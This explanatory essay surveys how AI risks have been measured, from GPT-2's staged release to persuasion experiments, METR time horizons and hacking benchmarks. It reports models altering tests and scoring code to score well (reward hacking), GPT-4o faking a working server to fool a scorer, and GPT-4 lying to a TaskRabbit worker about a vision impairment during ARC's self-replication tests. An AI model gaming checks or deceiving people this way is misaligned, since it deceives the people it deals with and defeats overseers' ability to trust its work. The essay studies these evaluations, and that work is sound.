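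The quiet outcome could not settle this argument, because critics could argue that the danger had been imaginary and defenders that the delay had worked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. But it restricted access less than either side's account suggests, because students had already replicated GPT-2 and one group had published its version. A later attempt at staged release went worse. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its makers first offered hosted access.

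### Counting AI in the 2024 elections

The same worry returned on a larger scale before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made false content easier to produce. Later counts were low. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed the cases of AI use in elections collected by *WIRED* magazine, found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

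These figures are good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, since investigators would probably have noticed a flood of convincing fake videos. They are weaker evidence about harm, because investigators can count only what someone has recognised as AI-made, and AI-written text is hard to recognise. Unlike the uncounted cases in a disease outbreak, which are mostly mild, the disinformation that investigators miss may be the most successful, because readers who don't suspect it have no reason to report it.

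Automatic detection is less useful than its accuracy suggests. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output. If a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and AI text, and 100 posts in 10,000 are AI-written, it will flag 95 AI posts and 495 human posts. About five in six flags will be wrong. OpenAI thought 95% was too low to rely on without other evidence, such as which accounts were posting and how fast.

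A count of items also leaves out how many people saw each one, and it misses private conversations with a chatbot. Propaganda can do damage without changing minds. According to an essay published by Brookings, a think tank, the Russian Internet Research Agency, a main source of misinformation in the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench people's attitudes.

The absence of visible harm is even weaker evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Suppose that someone in early 2019 saw a 50% chance that text generators would become a serious tool for disinformation, and thought that even if they did, there was an 80% chance of seeing no misuse in the first nine months, because people need time to build the tools. If harmless text generators would certainly have led to nine months without misuse, then seeing none should lower the probability from 50% to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1),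 or 44%. Solaiman and colleagues gave a reason to expect a delay, which was that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently. They predicted that somebody would eventually offer an easy public service for generating text in bulk, but could not say when.

### Measuring persuasion in conversation

Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments, without waiting for incidents. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with 19 language models. The models argued for stances on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between participants a model tried to persuade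 and a control group.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Studies of static text, including all the GPT-2 studies, could not have measured this difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested what makes a model more persuasive. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, could add more, raising the original effect by as much as 51%. They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply will change a person's mind the most. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, raised the average effect from 8.3 points to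 10.6, a 27% increase. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open-weight Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
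| Prompt to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out disagreeing, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. But falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and models that make more claims seem to get more of them wrong.

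Much of this is an elicitation gap. The smallest Llama model tested with the reward model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A test of the Llama model as downloaded would have measured about two-thirds of the persuasive effect it had with the reward model.

A prompt that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and reused the prompt that asks for facts. It slightly increased the persuasive effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 percentage points to 13. A tester who used only that prompt because of the earlier result would have underestimated GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter.

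Chen and colleagues also compared AI with ordinary campaigning. Conversations with the models raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The estimate of AI's persuasiveness relative to humans rose at least partly because the models tested were newer.

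In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against stronger human opponents. AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and been paid to research them. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. This fits the idea that AI wins by delivering more claims.

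AI's advantage extended to behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

However, the effects on attitudes faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A persuasion score taken immediately after a conversation therefore overstates lasting change, because people have not yet had time to return toward their earlier views. This error is in the opposite direction from delay bias, which makes an early death rate too low.

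### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all these participants were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used a normal chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

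Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues translate these effects into shifts in support for a hypothetical ballot proposal of 1 percentage point for stealth (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the figure to 60%. But lack of exposure cannot fully explain the weak effect. Even if the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, its effect on the people it reached was only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of open conversation. The chatbot mentioned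 basic income only in passing, at most once per session, and people may have paid little attention.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This seems right for a company that secretly steers its chatbot. However, the tenfold gap may be too large, because they measured the effect of open conversation immediately, before it could fade. AI can also be used to influence voters in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, and a campaign that contacts voters can choose the subject.

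The stealth trial ended five weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It measured opinions on one policy, not votes, so it cannot show whether AI affected those elections.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI had decided how to treat persuasion before most of this evidence appeared. Its Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and sets capability thresholds for them. The beta version tracked persuasion alongside hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion by April 2025. This was the highest level at which the company had said it would release a model, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). That month, OpenAI removed persuasion from the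 framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria for tracked risks, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It would instead handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

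Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of Brookings said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their guidelines just as their systems came close to posing them. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a less clear-cut risk than help with a weapon or cyberattack.

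The case for removing persuasion is stronger under OpenAI's definition of severe harm than without it. No experiment comes close to linking persuasion with thousands of deaths, but the definition excludes an election decided by AI unless somebody can show the required deaths or economic damage. The definition also does not explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a research category, the class OpenAI created for abilities that fail the five criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. Usage rules also apply only to the models that OpenAI controls, and a small open-weight model with a reward model can be about as persuasive as some of those.

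OpenAI changed the question it was asking about persuasion, but did not report that its models had become less persuasive or that the "medium" rating had been wrong.

### GPT-2 and the danger it stood for

Fears about GPT-2 itself now look overstated. The people OpenAI could monitor did almost nothing with it, its stories barely changed readers' views, and its writing often became incoherent. A government might have used it undetected, but there is no sign that any did so with much effect.

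The later experiments do not show that the 2019 warning was right, because they tested different systems doing a different job. OpenAI had worried about cheap text in bulk, while the large effects come from a model arguing with one person at a time. For the same reason, GPT-2's harmless record is weak evidence that current models are safe. Estimates of how well AI can persuade have risen since then, both because newer models are better at it and because researchers have learned how to prompt and train them to persuade. Estimates of its effect in everyday life are low and rest largely on one trial of one policy. These estimates could rise if many people start choosing to discuss politics with AI at length, or if campaigns find ways to start those conversations themselves.

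## Working without supervision: GPT-4 and later models measured again

OpenAI's first warning about GPT-2 only listed possible misuses. Four years later, before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, test whether the model could survive without human help by acquiring money and computers and copying itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes ARC's preliminary finding that the model was "ineffective" at this.

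### The 2023 test and its limits

ARC put GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a rented server, a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. ARC tested it on parts of this problem, such as phishing a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. GPT-4 could do some of them. In one trial, it got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

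ARC had several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer text and was better at solving some problems. ARC also could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI said that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. The published result was therefore a lower bound, measured on versions that the public never used.

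Later that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of testing more fully. The researchers built four simple agents, each a model together with its scaffold, and tested them on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, self-copying and adapting to new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the results could not rule out the danger in near-future agents. They also expected fine-tuning to make existing models much more competent, even if the training did not target self-copying.

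In 2024, OpenAI tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on similar tasks. The main task was to use a cloud computing account to set up an open-source language model that other programs could query. Easier versions included hints. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials. The model usually managed individual steps, such as logging in to a server, but could not reliably chain them. It also failed all 10 trials on a selection of METR's machine learning tasks.

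The formula that Nishiura and colleagues used for outbreaks with no deaths also applies here. If the trials were independent and equally hard, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% even with no successes in 100 trials. That limit holds only for the tools and prompts OpenAI used, so it does not answer ARC's question about fine-tuning. But if GPT-4 had been close to surviving on its own in early 2023, a newer model from the same company would probably have succeeded at least once.

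### What better training and better tools added

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much a model's score could rise after its initial training. It compared a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text with the version OpenAI first released and the June 2023 update. All three used the same basic scaffold, which let them run commands and Python code.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in steps. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling, then added tools for editing files, browsing the web and looking at images. In the last step, the model proposed eight possible actions at a time, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. METR used the same series of scaffolds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

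The test had 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Scores had levelled off by that limit, whereas in AISI's later hacking tests they kept rising with larger budgets.

| GPT-4 agent | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Raw model, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) |
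| June 2023 version, basic scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 version, best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's own work on the agent added only 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. AutoGPT and a scaffold built with LangChain, both open source, did noticeably worse than METR's most basic scaffold with the same model.

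The rise from 5% to 30% partly reflects changes in the model, because OpenAI's post-training produced new versions of GPT-4. Only the last 8 points came from measuring the same version better. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent, outsiders will struggle to make it dramatically more capable.

METR gave reasons why its figures might be wrong in either direction. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made the effect of post-training look too large. It had also kept some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 agent solve part of them, which exaggerates differences between agents of about that ability. On the other hand, it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, left out many obvious techniques, and used tasks that were not especially dangerous. OpenAI may have trained its models less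 on dangerous tasks, so more easy improvements could remain there.

METR ran the experiment to help testers choose a safety margin that would cover improvements the developer might make before the next test, as well as improvements by outsiders who had stolen the model. It did not propose a number, and its results suggest that no single number would work. A tester would have needed to allow for 33 more points after testing the raw GPT-4, but only about 8 after testing the June version. It is also unclear what 8 points on fairly easy tasks would mean for a dangerous task.

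### From success rates to time horizons

A score of 38% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The first version had 170 tasks. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest was an eight-hour job to speed up a program for testing trading strategies.

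For most tasks, METR took the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. The curve that METR fits to a model's successes and failures is a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

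Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86. The model should then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that it was four to six times shorter.

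A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR found that, among tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on real problems in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that METR rates at two hours could therefore take someone who knows the project about 7 to 24 minutes.

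Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They trusted this trend more than the estimate for any one model. If METR had picked easy tasks, every model would look better, but the growth rate would stay roughly the same.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger collection of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

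| Model | Old horizon in minutes (interval) | New horizon in minutes (interval) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |

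Nearly all the new estimates fell inside the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. One exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0 minutes.

METR had also replaced the software it used to run the tests, but it attributes only a small share of the changes to this. It attributes most of them to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. For example, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old tasks and old software, 116 minutes with the new tasks and old software, and 119 minutes when METR changed both.

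Horizon estimates can vary a lot by chance. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 minutes with the new. That is a rise of 34%, but METR found no statistically significant difference in the model's scores. A rise of 29%, like o3's, is therefore weak evidence that the first estimate was too low.

The revision also changed the trend, although the old and new trend lines are fitted to mostly the same models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The trend became steeper because the revision lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, in which case the steeper trend partly reflects a change in what was measured. Kwa and colleagues were right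 that an easier or harder set of tasks shifts all models' horizons together, but a set with a different balance of short and long tasks can widen the gap between old and new models.

A reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks may help explain why GPT-4's estimates fell so far. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the GPT-4 estimates in the table lie within that flat range, where a few extra failures can halve the horizon without meaning that the model is much weaker than people had thought.

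The online essay *METR Time Horizons* cited the revision as confirmation that progress had sped up to about tenfold a year. However, METR's old tasks had already shown that rate, with a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024. The new tasks shortened the estimate to 89 days. Most of the speed-up therefore came from newer models, and the revision only made it look larger. Some readers pointed out in the comments that 80% horizons had recently grown more slowly, which could mean that noise was inflating the newest 50% horizons.

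Errors in the human times affect individual models' horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR could still have distorted the trend if it gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because long tasks would then look too short and the newest models' horizons would be too low.

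### Loopholes, leaks and rejected work

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. By June 2025, the newest models were finding ways to score well on METR's tasks without doing them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that altered the tests or the scoring code, or obtained an existing solution. METR's human reviewers look for such runs, and any they miss count as successes. Their job will probably get harder, since more capable models can find subtler loopholes.

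A model can also fool an automatic scorer without tampering with it. In a few of the GPT-4o trials, the model started a web server that looked right from outside but had no language model behind it. The scorer passed these runs, but OpenAI recorded no successes because people also read through what the model had done.

Scores can also be inflated when test problems leak into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, takes its problems from the public code of projects such as Django. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), a page by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. But many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which would lower scores, so the benchmark's retirement does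 not establish that its scores were too high overall.

Kwa and colleagues had used the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to check their trend in 2025. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on it, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. The researchers suspected that the human time estimates for the easier problems were too short. Leaked problems could also have made the doubling look faster if newer models had seen more of them, but the researchers did not test this.

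Even when an AI agent solves a problem it has not seen before without cheating, its work may pass the tests and still be unusable. A software maintainer can reject working code because it is hard to read or lacks documentation. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged all of their work than when it relied on automatic tests.

Whether the automatic score is too high depends on what it is used for. A company that wants to replace programmers should care whether the maintainer would accept the code. A model trying to copy itself to another server, the danger ARC was testing for in 2023, needs code that runs, and nobody has to approve it. The automatic score may be closer to the right measure of that danger.

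Test results can also mislead if developers train their models on the kinds of task that testers use. The online essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important part of METR's range had only 14 tasks, mostly hacking puzzles and machine learning jobs. OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its programming models for such work. One or two more successes would lengthen the horizon considerably, and the gain might not carry over to other work. METR warned in January 2026 that horizons differ greatly between fields. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, partly because of the models' poor vision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes.

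### Running out of hard tasks

A fitted curve can locate the 50% point only if the model fails often enough on the longest tasks. When it solves most of them, the point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes in a few results move it a long way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Many of the human times at that length are also guesses, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

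Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted on 14 January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she thought this was much too conservative. The best model at the time of her forecast had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor more than doubled that within weeks. Her forecast went wrong because the new model was better than she had expected from the trend, not because METR had corrected an old measurement.

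The old collection of tasks could not precisely measure horizons above about 16 hours and could only show that a model's horizon was at least that long. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in May 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR called measurements in this range unstable and stopped giving precise figures above it.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new collection has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling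 roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving here too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

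Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a general index of AI ability to estimate the horizons METR's method would give for OpenAI's and Google's models. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its employees' real tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon on those tasks works out at about 12 minutes.

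Part of this gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's times are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in its comparison. If OpenAI's times are for its own employees, adjusting for this difference could shrink a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The rest of the gap probably reflects real weaknesses on messy work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

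METR may not be able to keep adding longer tasks, because somebody has to spend weeks doing each one to find out how long it takes. The forum thread *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* discusses alternatives, such as training AI judges to estimate a task's difficulty or studying how people already use AI at work. One contributor thinks METR might be able to tell next year whether AI gives people a tenfold uplift, but not whether a model's horizon is longer than 200 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model with a 40-hour horizon today will be followed by one with a 200-hour horizon in a little over eight months.

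## Hacking: what better tools and larger budgets revealed

In METR's experiment with GPT-4, a better scaffold added only 8 percentage points to the score. On hacking tests, better scaffolds and larger token budgets have added far more. A likely reason is that a computer can immediately check whether an attack worked, so a model can use extra attempts and time to correct its mistakes.

### The same model with better tools

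In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some of the tests, a model had to find a flaw in a short program and write an input that would trigger it. The models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt either hacking or defence against it.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the tests again later that year. They thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. In Meta's version, the model had to read a whole program and answer without first reasoning in writing or trying anything out, whereas a human researcher would make a guess, test it and use the result to guess again.

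Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model work more like that. The model could reason at length, look up parts of the program, run short scripts for calculations, and watch the program run. Software then checked whether its answer worked. The model had up to 20 separate attempts, each with up to 16 steps.

In one test, the model had to make a program print a score that normal use could never produce. In the other, it had to make the program crash. The scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is perfect, were:

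| Setup | Forbidden score | Crash | Crash, shortcut removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's paper | 0.05 | 0.16 | not tested |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Most of the gain on the first test came from the tools. One attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored only 0.20, all of it for partly correct answers.

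Better tools account for only part of the improvement on the crash test. Glazunov and Brand compared their 0.76 with 0.24, apparently the best score by any model in Meta's paper, but GPT-4 Turbo's own score there was 0.16. Detecting crashes more reliably doubled that to 0.32 before anyone gave the model better tools. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. When they removed it, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The poor setup had therefore lowered Meta's early estimate, while the shortcut had slightly raised it and had also inflated the re-test.

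On the corrected crash test, the tools made little difference until the model could also try repeatedly. If GPT-4 Turbo had had the same 32% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would be expected to solve more than 99.9% of them within 20 attempts (1 − (1 − 0.32)^20). It reached 55%, so repetition helped with tasks it could sometimes solve and probably did nothing for many of the others.

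Counting the best of 20 attempts is reasonable when a hacker has their own copy of the program and can throw away the failures. It would overstate the threat to a company's live network, where any failed attempt might alert somebody.

Weaker models gained less from the tools. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the first test went from 0.19 with Meta's prompt to 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can chain several tools together. But some of the apparent weakness came from the instructions. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

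Even so, Project Zero thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. Every test program contained a flaw, and the model always had the information it needed to feed the program input. In a large real system, much of the work is deciding where to look. The re-test overturned Meta's estimate of what models could do on these tasks but left its conclusion about disruption largely unchanged.

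### How long to let a model work

Testers also limit how many tokens or steps a model may use, which keeps tests cheap and comparable. For a long time these limits hardly affected results, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and so gained little from a larger budget.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much higher limits: 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

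Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could put it above a capability threshold. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5 points. Gaining another 5 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens.

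These budgets are small for an attacker. A run at AISI's limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing costs much more in total because a reliable estimate requires running many tasks several times each, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and 30% succeed, a success costs about $33. With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mainly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place for a tester with limited money to stop. But a rich attacker might spend more, so the success rate at that budget is only a lower bound.

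AISI warns that its samples were too small to determine exact success rates. It also could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the scaffold, which included a tool that condensed the history of a long run so the model could keep track of it.

In its later work on budgets, AISI found gains outside hacking too. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on maths and academic questions by about 22%. The exception was HealthBench, a medical test on which every model's score levelled off. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. If that is right, early tests are more likely to underestimate a model's hacking ability than its ability to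 give medical advice.

### Why a cap hides long tasks and new models

AISI also looked at 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a,

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. The fit is loose, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software.

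A model uses millions of tokens even on a task that would take a human an hour. With a cap of 2.5 million, it has more than enough tokens to finish short tasks but runs out partway through long ones, and the tester records a failure even if the model was on course to succeed. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

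A time horizon is especially sensitive to this error because it depends on where success falls off as tasks get longer. Raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in its set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is longer than any task tested unless AISI has since added longer ones. The horizon clearly rose, though, because models solved tasks with the larger budget that they had failed with the smaller one.

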